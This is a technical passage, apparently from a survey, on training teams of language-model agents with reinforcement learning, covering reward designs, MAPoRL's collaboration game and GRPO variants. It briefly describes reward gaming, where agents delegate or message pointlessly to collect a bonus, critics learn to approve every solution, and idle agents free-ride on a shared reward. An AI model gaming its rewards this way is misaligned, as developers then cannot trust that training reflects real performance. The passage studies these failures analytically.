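Zhang's survey classifies 51 works by reward type. Hybrids are the largest group, with 15 works, while ten works use a shared reward and four use an individual one. Zhang selected the works by hand, so the counts don't show how common each type is across the field. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) has one of the simplest shared designs. It trains every token on one team-wide advantage, without estimating any agent's contribution.

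*JADE* (2026) is a typical hybrid of shared and individual rewards. It trains a planner, which lays out the steps for answering a question, together with the executors that carry them out. When the episode ends, the team shares a reward based on the quality of the result and the resources used to produce it. An agent whose output breaks the required format, such as a planner that writes an invalid plan, also gets −1 at that step.

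Format errors suit an individual penalty because a simple rule can detect them and it is clear which agent made them. Judging whether a correctly formatted plan was good is much harder, and *JADE* leaves that to the team's reward.

A more ambitious approach defines success separately for each role. Zong and colleagues' WaltzRL method trains a conversation agent together with a critic, which earns a reward only when its suggestions improve the conversation agent's next response. This resembles MAPoRL's $\beta$ bonuses, but with only one critic and one partner, it is clearer which agent influenced the other. But the critic can earn little reward when the first response is already good, which should happen more often as the conversation agent improves.

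### Rewards for teamwork and speed

A lead agent that can create helpers may still do all the work itself, and if it never delegates during training, the algorithm has no examples of good delegation to reinforce. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a DeepSeek model, describes an experimental team mode in which a lead agent creates teammates, gives them tasks and exchanges messages with them while they all edit the same files. The reward for this mode combines the team's performance on the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for taking too long. The report doesn't give the formula or the weights.

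The time penalty uses an estimate that the report calls derived latency. The episode is represented as a graph of events, with links showing which events had to wait for which others. Each token of text counts as a fixed amount of time, while tool use counts as the time it actually took. The derived latency is the duration of the longest chain of events that had to happen one after another.

Suppose the lead plans for 10 seconds, two teammates then work in parallel for 60 and 40 seconds, and the lead spends 15 seconds combining the results. The derived latency is 10 + 60 + 15 = 85 seconds, although the agents did 125 seconds of work. Speeding up the 40-second job would not reduce the latency, but moving 10 seconds of work from the slower teammate to the faster one would reduce it to 75 seconds. A reward based on ordinary clock time would also favor this change, but clock time also depends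 on how busy the servers are, which the agents can't control.

Agents can exploit the bonus by delegating pointless tasks and sending pointless messages. The time penalty discourages this only when the extra work lengthens the longest chain. In the example, the faster teammate could spend its spare 20 seconds sending useless messages without increasing the derived latency.

In contrast, *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) penalises redundant turns, overlong messages and reopening settled decisions. These penalties are in the coordination part of its reward, and the other parts cover quality, speed and compliance with rules. Coordination has the most weight early in training, to prevent unnecessary messages, and quality has more weight later. Training converged more slowly without the coordination part.

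The two designs don't necessarily contradict each other, because they address different problems. A bonus for communication helps when a lead agent does everything alone, but it would make things worse when agents already talk too much. Rewarding communication early in training and then phasing out the bonus might be sensible, but neither paper tests that.

DeepSeek's teams beat single agents at every time limit on two programming benchmarks. On ProgramBench, with eight hours per attempt, 30.0% of the teams' attempts scored at least 95%, compared with 20.4% for single agents. These preliminary results compare the best team setup DeepSeek observed with its best single-agent setup. They don't isolate the effect of the bonus or the penalty, so we can't tell whether either helped.

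### Rewards from the discussion itself

The designs so far all depend on some outside judgement of the work. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, do without one by having the agents judge each other. For each step of a discussion, the system picks an agent at random. One step proposes a solution, the next looks for flaws in it, and a third scores the solution in light of the criticism:

| Score | Meaning | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
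|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is correct and the criticism is wrong or unhelpful | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The solution is mostly correct, but the criticism found minor flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The criticism found a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

The agent that assigns the score gets a reward of 0 for any valid score and −1 for one in the wrong format, so its reward does not depend directly on which agent wins.

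This is almost the reverse of a shared reward. The solver and the critic always split a total of 1, so one can gain only if the other loses. They can't both gain by approving a bad solution, and the critic has a reason to look for real mistakes. A drawback is that the rewards don't show progress. The solver's and critic's rewards average 0.5 by construction, however good or bad the solutions are, yet Xue and colleagues report that average rewards stayed around 0.5 and interpret this as a sign of stable training.

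Their better evidence comes from removing parts of the design. In one variant, they removed the separate scoring step and had critics vote directly on each solution. The solver's reward was its share of supporting votes, and critics earned rewards for agreeing with each other. Rewards rose towards the maximum of 1 as the agents learned to approve everything. In another variant, they removed the criticism but kept the scoring. Rewards started at around 0.8 and fell because the agents became increasingly strict judges. After training, both variants performed worse than the untrained model.

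With the full design, four small Qwen agents improved by 1.75 percentage points in debate, averaged over seven benchmarks. Xue and colleagues also trained agents with a version of MAPoRL that checked answers by rule instead of with a trained validator, and these agents gained about 1.4 points. The benchmarks used at most 500 questions each, so a gap this small means little. Still, the agents trained with the full design did about as well without any outside check.

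CoMAS had a much larger advantage in another conversation format, AutoGen, where it raised GSM8K accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4%. But a single untrained model gets 84.0% on those questions, so the format itself caused most of the drop in accuracy, and training recovered only part of it.

The weak point of CoMAS is that its agents can assign wrong scores, and nothing outside the group corrects them. The agents have no direct reason to cheat when scoring, but if the solver, critic and scorer share a misconception, a wrong solution gets a 3, and training makes the agents more likely to produce it again.

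## Why training one agent at a time can fail: MAPoRL's two-player model

Park and colleagues argue that the simpler approach of training one agent and leaving its partners unchanged can fail, because an agent whose partner rarely collaborates will learn not to collaborate either. Their argument uses a small game that leaves out language and models only the choice between working together and working alone.

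### The game

In each turn, two agents choose whether to collaborate or act independently. Collaborating represents offering an exploratory idea or a partial solution, which is less likely to be correct by itself but may help solve a hard problem. Acting independently represents a conventional attempt. An agent receives a reward of $R_{col}$ for collaborating and a higher reward, $R_{ind}$, for acting independently. Once the agents have collaborated enough, they reach what Park and colleagues call synergy, and each then receives a reward of 1 per turn whatever it does.

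With only two turns, the second is easy to solve. If the agents have reached synergy, their choices no longer matter, and if they haven't, acting independently pays more. So only the first choice matters. An agent's total reward over both turns is:

| | Partner collaborates first | Partner acts independently first |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent collaborates first** | $R_{col} + 1$ | $R_{col} + R_{ind}$ |
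| **Agent acts independently first** | $2R_{ind}$ | $2R_{ind}$ |

This table doesn't match the paper's description of the game, which adds up the collaborative acts of all agents and sets the threshold for synergy at one, so a single agent could reach it alone. In the table, synergy requires both agents to collaborate. The table is probably what Park and colleagues meant, since their longer simulations also count only the turns in which both agents collaborate.

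If one collaborative act were enough for synergy, an agent with a collaborating partner would get $R_{ind} + 1$ for acting independently and only $R_{col} + 1$ for collaborating, so it would do better to free-ride. In the table's version, free-riding removes the synergy.

### A partner that never changes

Suppose the partner collaborates with probability $\pi$, and training doesn't affect it. Collaborating then pays $R_{col} + R_{ind} + \pi(1 - R_{ind})$ on average, while acting independently always pays $2R_{ind}$. Collaborating is at least as good if

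$$\pi \ge \frac{R_{ind} - R_{col}}{1 - R_{ind}}$$

The numerator is what the agent gives up in the first turn, and the denominator is what it gains in the second if the partner collaborates too. The partner has to collaborate at least 75% of the time when $R_{ind} = 0.6$ and $R_{col} = 0.3$, but only 20% of the time when $R_{ind} = 0.5$ and $R_{col} = 0.4$.

If the partner falls short of this, better training of the first agent won't help. Its best response is to act independently, even when both agents would earn more by collaborating.

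### Two agents that both learn

When both agents learn, each one's best choice depends on what the other is learning. In the first example, each agent gets 1.3 if both collaborate and 1.2 if both act independently. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An agent's payoff drops from 1.3 to 1.2 if it alone stops collaborating, and from 1.2 to 0.9 if it alone starts.

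Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. (Zarov and colleagues used such games to test Avalon-M1.) To predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, Park and colleagues rely on a theorem from Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*. They give each agent a small extra reward for behaving randomly, with a weight $\tau$. If both agents collaborate with probability $p$, an equilibrium has to satisfy

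$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau}}, \qquad \Delta = p(1 - R_{ind}) - (R_{ind} - R_{col})$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more collaborating pays than acting independently. If $\tau$ is very large, $p$ is close to one half. The prediction comes from following this solution as $\tau$ shrinks to zero. In a symmetric game with two choices, it ends at the choice that pays more against a partner who flips a fair coin. Setting $\pi = 1/2$ in the earlier inequality shows that the agents end up collaborating if

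$$1 > 3R_{ind} - 2R_{col}$$

The proof in the MAPoRL paper contains this condition, but the result as stated swaps the two rewards and has $3R_{col} - 2R_{ind}$ instead. It also requires 1 to exceed $2R_{ind} - R_{col}$, which just means that collaborating together pays more than acting independently together. The swap changes the prediction in the first example:

| | $R_{ind}=0.6$, $R_{col}=0.3$ | $R_{ind}=0.5$, $R_{col}=0.4$ |
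|---|---|---|
| Both collaborate | 1.3 each | 1.4 each |
| Both act independently | 1.2 each | 1.0 each |
| $3R_{ind} - 2R_{col}$ (must be below 1) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Corrected prediction | Independence | Collaboration |
| Prediction as printed | Collaboration | Collaboration |
| Probability of collaborating at $\tau = 0.1$ | 6% | 98% |

The swapped term is always below 1, so it never excludes any case. As printed, the result would mean that agents who learn together always find the better of the two outcomes. Under the corrected version, they can settle for 1.2 each when 1.3 was available.

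The two-player model also complicates the case for co-training. Two agents learning together collaborate on the same questions as one agent trained with a fixed partner who collaborates at random half the time. If the fixed partner collaborates 70% of the time, the trained agent collaborates on more questions than in either case. Park and colleagues' longer simulations draw $R_{ind}$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and $R_{col}$ uniformly between 0 and $R_{ind}$. With those distributions, an agent in the two-turn game should learn to collaborate on 62% of questions with the 70% partner, compared with 55% for two agents learning together.

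Co-training still produces more synergy, because the partner changes too. Under co-training, both agents collaborate on 55% of questions. With a fixed partner that collaborates 70% of the time, the trained agent collaborates on 62% of questions, but both agents do so on only 43%. Co-training therefore helps in this game by making the partner reliable. With a fixed partner that always collaborated, both would collaborate on 69% of questions.

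### Raising or sharing the reward

Park and colleagues conclude that agents may need extra incentives to collaborate, and use this to motivate the bonuses for correcting and persuading. Increasing the synergy reward does lead to collaboration in the game. In the first example, any value above 1.2 is enough for two learning agents to collaborate. But a higher reward also helps an agent that trains alone. At 1.3, its partner has to collaborate only 43% of the time instead of 75%.

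Sharing the reward would also solve the problem in this game. Suppose both agents get the average of their two rewards. If only one collaborates in the first example, each gets 1.05. Against a coin-flipping partner, an agent earns 1.175 on average by collaborating and 1.125 by acting independently, so the agents learn to collaborate. More generally, they learn to collaborate whenever they earn more when both collaborate than when both act independently. The printed condition is therefore correct for a fully shared reward.

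This works because an agent that is the only one to collaborate no longer bears the whole loss. The game has no credit assignment problem to offset this benefit, because each agent has only two choices and the rewards are known exactly.

### Ten and twenty turns

Park and colleagues also simulated games of ten and twenty turns. They varied the number of joint collaborations needed for synergy from four to nine in the shorter game and from nine to nineteen in the longer one. For each setting, they measured how often an agent collaborated in the first turn, averaged over 5,000 random pairs of rewards.

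In one condition, a single agent chose its best response to a partner that collaborated with a fixed probability of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The agent tended to avoid collaborating, even with the most cooperative partner. In the other condition, both agents adapted and collaborated much more often.

The long games are much harder for a partner that chooses at random. If synergy requires nine joint collaborations in ten turns, the partner has to collaborate in each of the first nine turns for the agents to benefit. A partner that collaborates with probability 0.7 does this 4% of the time, and one with probability 0.5 does it 0.2% of the time. Even when four joint collaborations are enough, the partner with probability 0.5 needs eight turns on average, which leaves two turns of synergy, compared with six for two agents that always collaborate.

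In the simulations, a moderately cooperative partner isn't good enough when success takes sustained effort from both sides. This doesn't show that the agents have to learn together, because someone could first train the partner to collaborate, for example by supervised fine-tuning, and then train the other agent with that partner.

A frozen language model also differs from the fixed partner in the game because it can respond to the other agent's answers, even though its weights don't change. If a good partial solution makes the frozen model more likely to contribute something useful, an agent trained alone has an incentive to offer one. This incentive is absent from the game because the fixed partner collaborates with the same probability whatever the other agent does.

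The adaptive agents in the simulations don't learn by trial and error either. Park and colleagues calculated their behaviour by working backwards from the last turn and finding an equilibrium with $\tau = 0.1$ at each step. More turns of synergy put more payoff at stake, so some steps can have several equilibria, and they don't specify which one they used. They examined separately, in experiments, whether real language models behave like this.

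### Will real learners reach the predicted equilibrium?

Even in the two-turn game, the prediction depends on starting with a lot of randomness and slowly removing it. When $\tau$ is small, the game can have several equilibria, although Park and colleagues' formal statement treats the equilibrium at each value of $\tau$ as unique. The first example has three equilibria at $\tau = 0.02$, in which the agents collaborate almost never, 83% of the time or 99% of the time. Zhang (2012) proves in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* that in almost all games exactly one path leads from equal probabilities to a single equilibrium. The theorem predicts where that path ends, and an algorithm that starts elsewhere can end up at another equilibrium.

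Ordinary learning can start from unequal probabilities. In the first example, two agents that start out collaborating 80% of the time are above the 75% threshold, so each gains by collaborating more, and small updates move both towards full collaboration. If they start at 60%, small updates move both towards working independently. How often the models collaborate before training could therefore matter as much as the rewards.

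Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured this dependence in a simple stag hunt. The plain policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0% of the 441 combinations of starting probabilities they tried. When each agent's update also accounted for how its behaviour would affect the other agent's learning, the figure rose to 42.6%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to exploit the other, cooperation rose from 8% to between 32% and 37%. The results for neural networks were preliminary and noisier.

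MAPoRL's version of PPO has no such correction. Even the influence-aware reward accounts only for later answers in the same discussion, not for how the other agents' weights will change.

Collaboration can also be fragile once agents have learned it. In a stag hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), cautious agents settled for the hare and a combined return of about 20, while bolder agents hunted the stag and got about 60. But when their partner began to behave unpredictably, the bolder agents' returns fell sharply, while the cautious agents' returns barely changed. Agents trained together might have a similar problem if someone later replaces one of them.

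Two further results limit how far the theorem applies to language models. Zhang and Hofbauer show that the coin-flip rule can fail when the two players have different payoffs, as they might if a Phi-3 agent worked with a Qwen agent. Zhang's thesis shows that adding an option that is always worse than another can change which equilibrium the path leads to, even if no agent ends up choosing that option. A language model has a vast number of possible answers, most of them useless, so reducing them to two may be misleading.

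### How much training data does a team need?

MAPoRL's game is about whether agents learn to collaborate. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask how many training examples a team needs compared with a single model. They split one output into $K$ parts, with a separate agent writing each part in turn. They then calculate how many examples are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a single model, the number is at most proportional to

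$$\frac{d\,\log(LB/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the effective number of trainable parameters, $B$ limits their size, and $L$ limits how strongly a change in them can affect the output.

If the parts are independent, meaning that the reward for each depends only on that part, the largest agent's parameter count replaces $d$. When an output answers three unrelated questions, for instance, three agents that each have a third of the single model's parameters need about a third as many examples.

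If the reward for a part also depends on what came before it, the bound uses the total parameters of all the agents and multiplies the result by $K^2$. The same three agents would need up to nine times as many examples as the single model. To need no more examples than the single model, they could have only a ninth of its parameters in total. Su and Wu attribute the $K^2$ factor to early errors that later agents make worse.

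I suspect the factor of $K^2$ comes from the method of proof. A team is also a single policy that contains all the agents' parameters, so Su and Wu's single-model theorem should apply to it. That gives a bound without $K^2$, under which three agents with the same total number of parameters as one model would need about as many examples. These bounds are upper limits, so a higher one for teams doesn't prove that teams need more data.

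Developers can also treat dependent parts as independent, but they then train on a slightly wrong reward. The guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ is more than twice the largest error in that reward. For a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the three agents keep a slight advantage with an error of 0.02, if we ignore the logarithms, but lose it with an error of 0.03. At 0.05, there is no guarantee.

Su and Wu tested the theory on artificial data and on GSM8K, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Teams learned more efficiently than a single model when the task combined several separate questions. The single model did better when one agent in the team had to think about a problem and another had to solve it. Both differences grew with the number of agents. But in the tests on artificial data, the agents trained one after another, so those results are not evidence about co-training.

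The theory doesn't fit MAPoRL's debates well, because debating agents don't split up the output. It also assumes that the training questions are independent samples and that learning finds the team policy with the highest average reward on them. Under the second assumption, agents could never get stuck at 1.2 each when 1.3 was available, so the theory leaves out the problem MAPoRL's game describes.

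## Updating several models from joint rewards

The agents in MAPoRL's game know all the payoffs and can calculate their best choice. Real language models have to learn from sampled discussions which answers earn higher rewards, and each update changes them only a little.

### One MAPoRL update

The system first generates a batch of discussions, twelve in Park and colleagues' experiments. The validator then scores every answer, and the scores become rewards.

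An answer receives its whole reward at its last token. Every token also incurs a small penalty if the agent has drifted away from the original model. The reward for the token at position $x$ is

$$r_x = \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is last}]\,R - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $R$ is the answer's reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the agent. The KL divergence measures how much their probabilities for the next token differ, and is zero if they agree completely.

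With $\lambda$ set to 0.0002, the penalty only weakly limits how far an agent moves from the original model. Suppose the original model is evenly split between two tokens and the trained agent prefers one of them by 90% to 10%. The divergence at that token is 0.51. Even if this happened at every token of a maximum-length answer of 300 tokens, the total penalty would be only 0.03, while the validator's score can vary by up to 1.

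The algorithm then estimates an advantage for each token. The value model revises its prediction of the reward as the answer grows. Suppose it predicts 0.5 before a three-token answer, 0.7 after the first token and 0.4 after the second, and the answer then earns 0.8. The changes are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.4. Park and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which adds the later changes to each token's own, after multiplying each later change by a chosen factor once for every step it lies ahead. With a factor of 0, the second token gets −0.3. With a factor of 1, it gets +0.1, the final reward minus the prediction before that token. A lower factor makes the advantage depend more on the value model's predictions and less on the actual reward, which is noisier. With any factor, tokens in the same answer can get different advantages, whereas GRPO gives them all the same one.

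Finally, PPO updates each agent on the tokens it wrote, with the usual clipping, and the value model learns to predict better. The algorithm goes through each set of discussions four times. (The printed loss adds the PPO objective where it should subtract it. Minimising it as written would make good answers rarer, so this is surely another misprint.)

### Eight models on one base

Each agent has separate weights for each turn, so two agents that train on two turns need four policies and four value models. Eight full copies of Phi-3, which has 3.4 billion parameters, would take a lot of memory.

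Park and colleagues instead keep one compressed copy of Phi-3 frozen and train a small adapter for each policy and value model. An adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. Park and colleagues used $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$. If $W$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains nine million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 48,000. Each policy or value model adds less than 0.2% of the base model's parameters, so all eight together add less than 1.6%.

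The memory saving depends on the agents sharing a base model. When Park and colleagues paired Phi-3 with a Qwen or Llama model, they had to load two base models at once, and limited memory restricted them to two agents and two turns.

They also simplified the value model's input. The expected reward depends on the question, all the agents' earlier answers and the current answer so far, so in principle the value model should receive all of these. Theirs receives only the question and the current answer, on the assumption that the answer contains whatever matters from the earlier discussion.

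At the start of an answer, the value model has no answer text on which to base its prediction. Suppose agents usually score 0.9 in the second turn if someone was right in the first, and 0.3 if nobody was. A value model that reads only the question might predict 0.6 in both cases. An ordinary answer then scores 0.3 above the prediction after a good first turn and 0.3 below it after a bad one. These errors largely cancel over many discussions, but they make each update noisier.

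### Partners that keep changing

When agents train together, an answer that earned a high reward in one batch may earn less in the next, because the other agents now respond to it differently.

In the first example of MAPoRL's game, collaborating yields 0.02 more reward than acting independently if the partner collaborates 80% of the time, but 0.02 less if the partner does so 70% of the time. An agent can learn to collaborate from discussions with a partner at 80% while training on the same batch lowers that partner's rate to 70%. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents learning independently under these conditions are not guaranteed to converge.

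PPO's clipping limits each agent's update separately, so it only partly limits how much the agents' joint behavior changes. If three agents each raise the probability of an output by 20%, the probability that all three outputs occur together rises by 73%.

### Why ordinary GRPO fits badly

GRPO is attractive for training teams because it needs no value models. It compares each attempt with the group's average, which is fair only if all the attempts respond to the same prompt. This is true in the first turn of a debate, but from the second turn on, an agent's prompt includes the earlier answers, which differ between attempts. Four separate attempts at a problem produce four different second-turn prompts with one response each, so there are no responses to the same prompt to compare. Different roles add to the problem, since a programmer and a tester receive different instructions.

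The simplest option is to ignore all this and normalise every agent's rewards with the same group statistics. Suppose a team makes eight attempts at a question, and six succeed. A lead agent acts in all eight, but it calls a search agent in only three, of which one succeeds. The pooled mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, while the search agent's own figures are 0.33 and 0.47. Its advantages are:

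| Normalisation | Successful attempt | Each failed attempt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled over the team | +0.58 | −1.73 | −0.96 |
| Search agent's own statistics | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

Pooling gives the search agent little credit for its success and a heavy penalty for its failures, even if the lead calls it only when an attempt is already going badly. With enough samples, the effects of this on different outputs would cancel, and the average direction of the update wouldn't change. But three samples are too few for that, so the search agent mostly learns to avoid whatever it happened to write.

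If every agent acted once in every attempt and all received the same reward, the two rows would be identical. Unequal participation causes this distortion, while differing prompts are a problem in any discussion with more than one turn.

### MAGRPO: one advantage for the whole team

Liu and colleagues' MAGRPO scores the agents' joint output. It runs the whole team $G$ times on the same task and adds up the team's rewards from turn $t$ to the end, which gives a return $R_t^{(g)}$ for each attempt $g$. Every agent then learns from the same advantage:

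$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{h=1}^{G} R_t^{(h)}$$

Avalon-M1's team-wide advantage follows the same idea. MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, clip the update or penalise drift from the original model.

The group average replaces a central value model, which *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes as resource-intensive and unstable for language models. The group average works well for single-turn tasks, where each agent's prompt is the same in all $G$ attempts, but in multi-turn tasks it averages over attempts with different histories.

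In the main test, two Qwen coding models with 3 billion parameters each wrote a Python function together without communicating, one writing a helper function and the other the main function. The reward increased in stages, for correct structure, valid syntax, passing tests and a main function that used the helper. On a set of problems chosen to suit this division of labour, untrained teams passed 40–55% of the tests, while trained teams passed 71% in one turn and 75% when they could revise their code after error reports. On the standard HumanEval problems, untrained teams passed 41–56%, while trained teams passed 62% in one turn and 68% with revision. The model writing the main function often added a backup in case the helper failed.

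The multi-agent teams that MAGRPO was compared with were all untrained, so these results show that training helped, but not that MAGRPO is a good way to train. *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared MAGRPO with ordinary GRPO on the same kind of team, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and five training runs for each method. Ordinary GRPO did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on coding and mathematics, and MAGRPO fell slightly below the untrained team in three.

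### AT-GRPO: branching at every turn

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem of different prompts. (This is not the Zhao who wrote *SiriuS*.) In its method, AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), an agent writes four candidate outputs on each turn. All four respond to the same prompt, so the algorithm can compare them fairly. The candidate with the highest reward is added to the conversation, and the next agent writes four candidates in response.

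Each agent's reward is the team's result plus a score for its own job. A programmer's individual score is the share of official tests its code passes. A tester's is how well a known correct solution does on the tests the tester wrote.

Sampling four candidates at each turn and keeping the best takes no more outputs than running four separate conversations of the same length. But each candidate needs a score immediately, so its advantage doesn't include its effect on later turns. The agents also train on conversations made up of the best candidates, although in use they will have to work with their partners' ordinary outputs.

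Zhao and colleagues trained teams of two agents. With 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the success rates in percent were:

| Task | Untrained team | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Path planning | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
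| CodeContests | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

Ordinary GRPO made the team worse on all six coding and mathematics benchmarks, while AT-GRPO made it better, though only slightly on CodeContests and OlympiadBench. The paper's headline planning result, a rise from 14–47% to 96–99.5%, is relative to a single trained agent. Ordinary GRPO brought the team to the same level as AT-GRPO on Sudoku and path planning, so Sokoban is the only planning task where AT-GRPO's grouping made a large difference at this size.

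The damage from ordinary GRPO may not be typical. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, ordinary GRPO matched or beat the untrained team on eight of the nine tasks. Zhong and colleagues used the same six coding and mathematics benchmarks, and ordinary GRPO improved on their untrained team in all 12 comparisons. They didn't test AT-GRPO, so how much it would have added is unclear.

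Zhao and colleagues also report 88.7% on GSM8K with Phi-3, compared with 81.0% for MAPoRL. Nearly half of that lead existed before training, since their untrained team, which includes an agent that can run code, scored 84.4%.

### Dr. MAS: separate statistics for each agent

The second row of the search-agent table is the method that Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, propose. For agent $k$, the advantage is

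$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $R^i$ is the team's reward in attempt $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over the outputs that agent $k$ wrote. An attempt in which the agent acted twice counts twice.

Feng and colleagues argue that pooled statistics make the updates unstable. Compared with per-agent normalisation, pooling multiplies the expected squared size of agent $k$'s update by roughly

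$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the pooled figures. For the search agent in the example, this is 2.1. The derivation ignores clipping and treats the correlation between rewards and the rest of the gradient as small.

The formal result describes what happens as this factor goes to infinity, but the factor can't exceed $N-1$ in a group of $N$ attempts. The search experiments used groups of five attempts, so the factor was at most 4, which corresponds to updates about twice as large. Any larger spikes would need another cause.

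In practice, the method made training smoother. Feng and colleagues tested it on mathematics (with a solver and a verifier) and on questions that require searching for documents (with a verifier, a search agent and an answering agent). They report relative gains over ordinary GRPO of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points in average accuracy.

Much of the search gain comes from one of four setups, in which each agent had its own 7-billion-parameter model. Under ordinary GRPO, this team learned never to call the search agent, and its accuracy fell to 28.0%, compared with 43.8% under Dr. MAS. The gains in the other three setups were between 1 and 2.4 points.

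Feng and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately in the setup that had collapsed. Using the agent's own mean alone raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, and using its own standard deviation alone raised it to 42.9%. Either change prevented most of the damage, but these results don't show which matters more in a team that trains normally.

Per-agent normalisation still compares responses to different prompts, because it groups by agent and not by turn. It also gives no learning signal to an agent that acts in only one attempt of a group, because that agent's reward equals its own average.

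In *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a verifier together with Dr. MAS. The trained pair beat the untrained pair on all six of their mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy on AIME 2024 rising from 22.5% to 48.3%. They didn't compare Dr. MAS with ordinary GRPO, so the results are better evidence for joint training than for Dr. MAS's normalisation.

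They then added a more detailed signal. An outside model extracts facts from later messages in the discussion, and the agent recalculates the probabilities of its earlier tokens with selected facts in the prompt. Training reinforces the tokens that become more likely. This raised average accuracy by another 8.9 points, which suggests that assigning a single advantage to each output discards a lot of useful information.

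### SAT: one agent at a time

Sequential Agent Tuning, or *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), addresses the moving target by changing only one agent at a time. In each stage, the algorithm collects a batch of attempts from the current team and chooses an order for the agents. It updates the first agent while the others stay fixed. It then reweights the batch to estimate advantages for the updated team, updates the second agent, and so on. If an agent's KL divergence from its previous version exceeds a limit, the algorithm takes a smaller step.

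Updating several models together makes sense when they share one reward. If each agent's update improves the team's expected reward given what the others currently do, that reward can only rise. MAPoRL may have used individual rewards, in which case one agent's gain could be another's loss.

In practice, the algorithm only has estimates, so Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in one stage:

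$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \ge \sum_i L_i - \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_i A_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\delta_i}{2}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \zeta_i$$

$J$ is the team's expected reward, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. $L_i$ is the estimated gain from agent $i$'s update, $\delta_i$ is the limit on that update's KL divergence, $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\zeta_i$ is the error in estimating advantages. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agents choose independently given the same situation, and that the KL limit holds in every possible situation. The program checks only that the limit holds in most of the situations it samples.

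This bound guarantees improvement only if its right-hand side is positive, although Xie and colleagues call it a guarantee of monotonic improvement. An update within the limit $\delta$ can gain at most $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$, and the first penalty is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum. The bound can therefore be positive only if the discount $\gamma$ is below one half. Language-model training normally uses a discount close to 1, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the penalty is already nine times the largest possible gain. Smaller steps don't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink at the same rate. In the older single-agent bound behind trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO, the penalty shrinks faster than the gain, so small enough steps are safe.

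SAT may still work well without a useful guarantee. Xie and colleagues report that improvement failed in only 2.5–4.7% of cases in the first stage. Their main claim is that three Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each beat a single one with 32 billion on the AIME mathematics competitions. However, the paper gives inconsistent scores for the small team on AIME 2024. The main results table lists 86.3%, compared with 81.4% for the large model, but the text gives the small team 70.3%. The baseline in a later experiment, which replaces some agents with other models, matches the lower figure. If the lower figure is right, the small team loses by 11 points.

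In the replacement experiment, swapping two of the three agents for 8-billion-parameter models and continuing to train raised the average score from 56.5 to 66.9. Training the same mixed team from scratch reached 66.5, so replacing agents midway did not lower the final score. None of the experiments compare SAT with updating all the agents at once, so they don't show whether taking turns helps.

Updating agents in turn can also leave a team stuck. In the first example of MAPoRL's game, which has a fully shared reward, two agents that act independently would gain if both started collaborating, but would do worse if only one did. An algorithm that changes one agent at a time and accepts only improvements will therefore never get them to collaborate.

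## Free-riding and the division of credit

Under a fully shared reward, free-riding can reinforce itself. Whenever one agent idles and its partner succeeds, the update makes the idle agent's output more likely, even if that output was an empty message.

### What an idle agent learns

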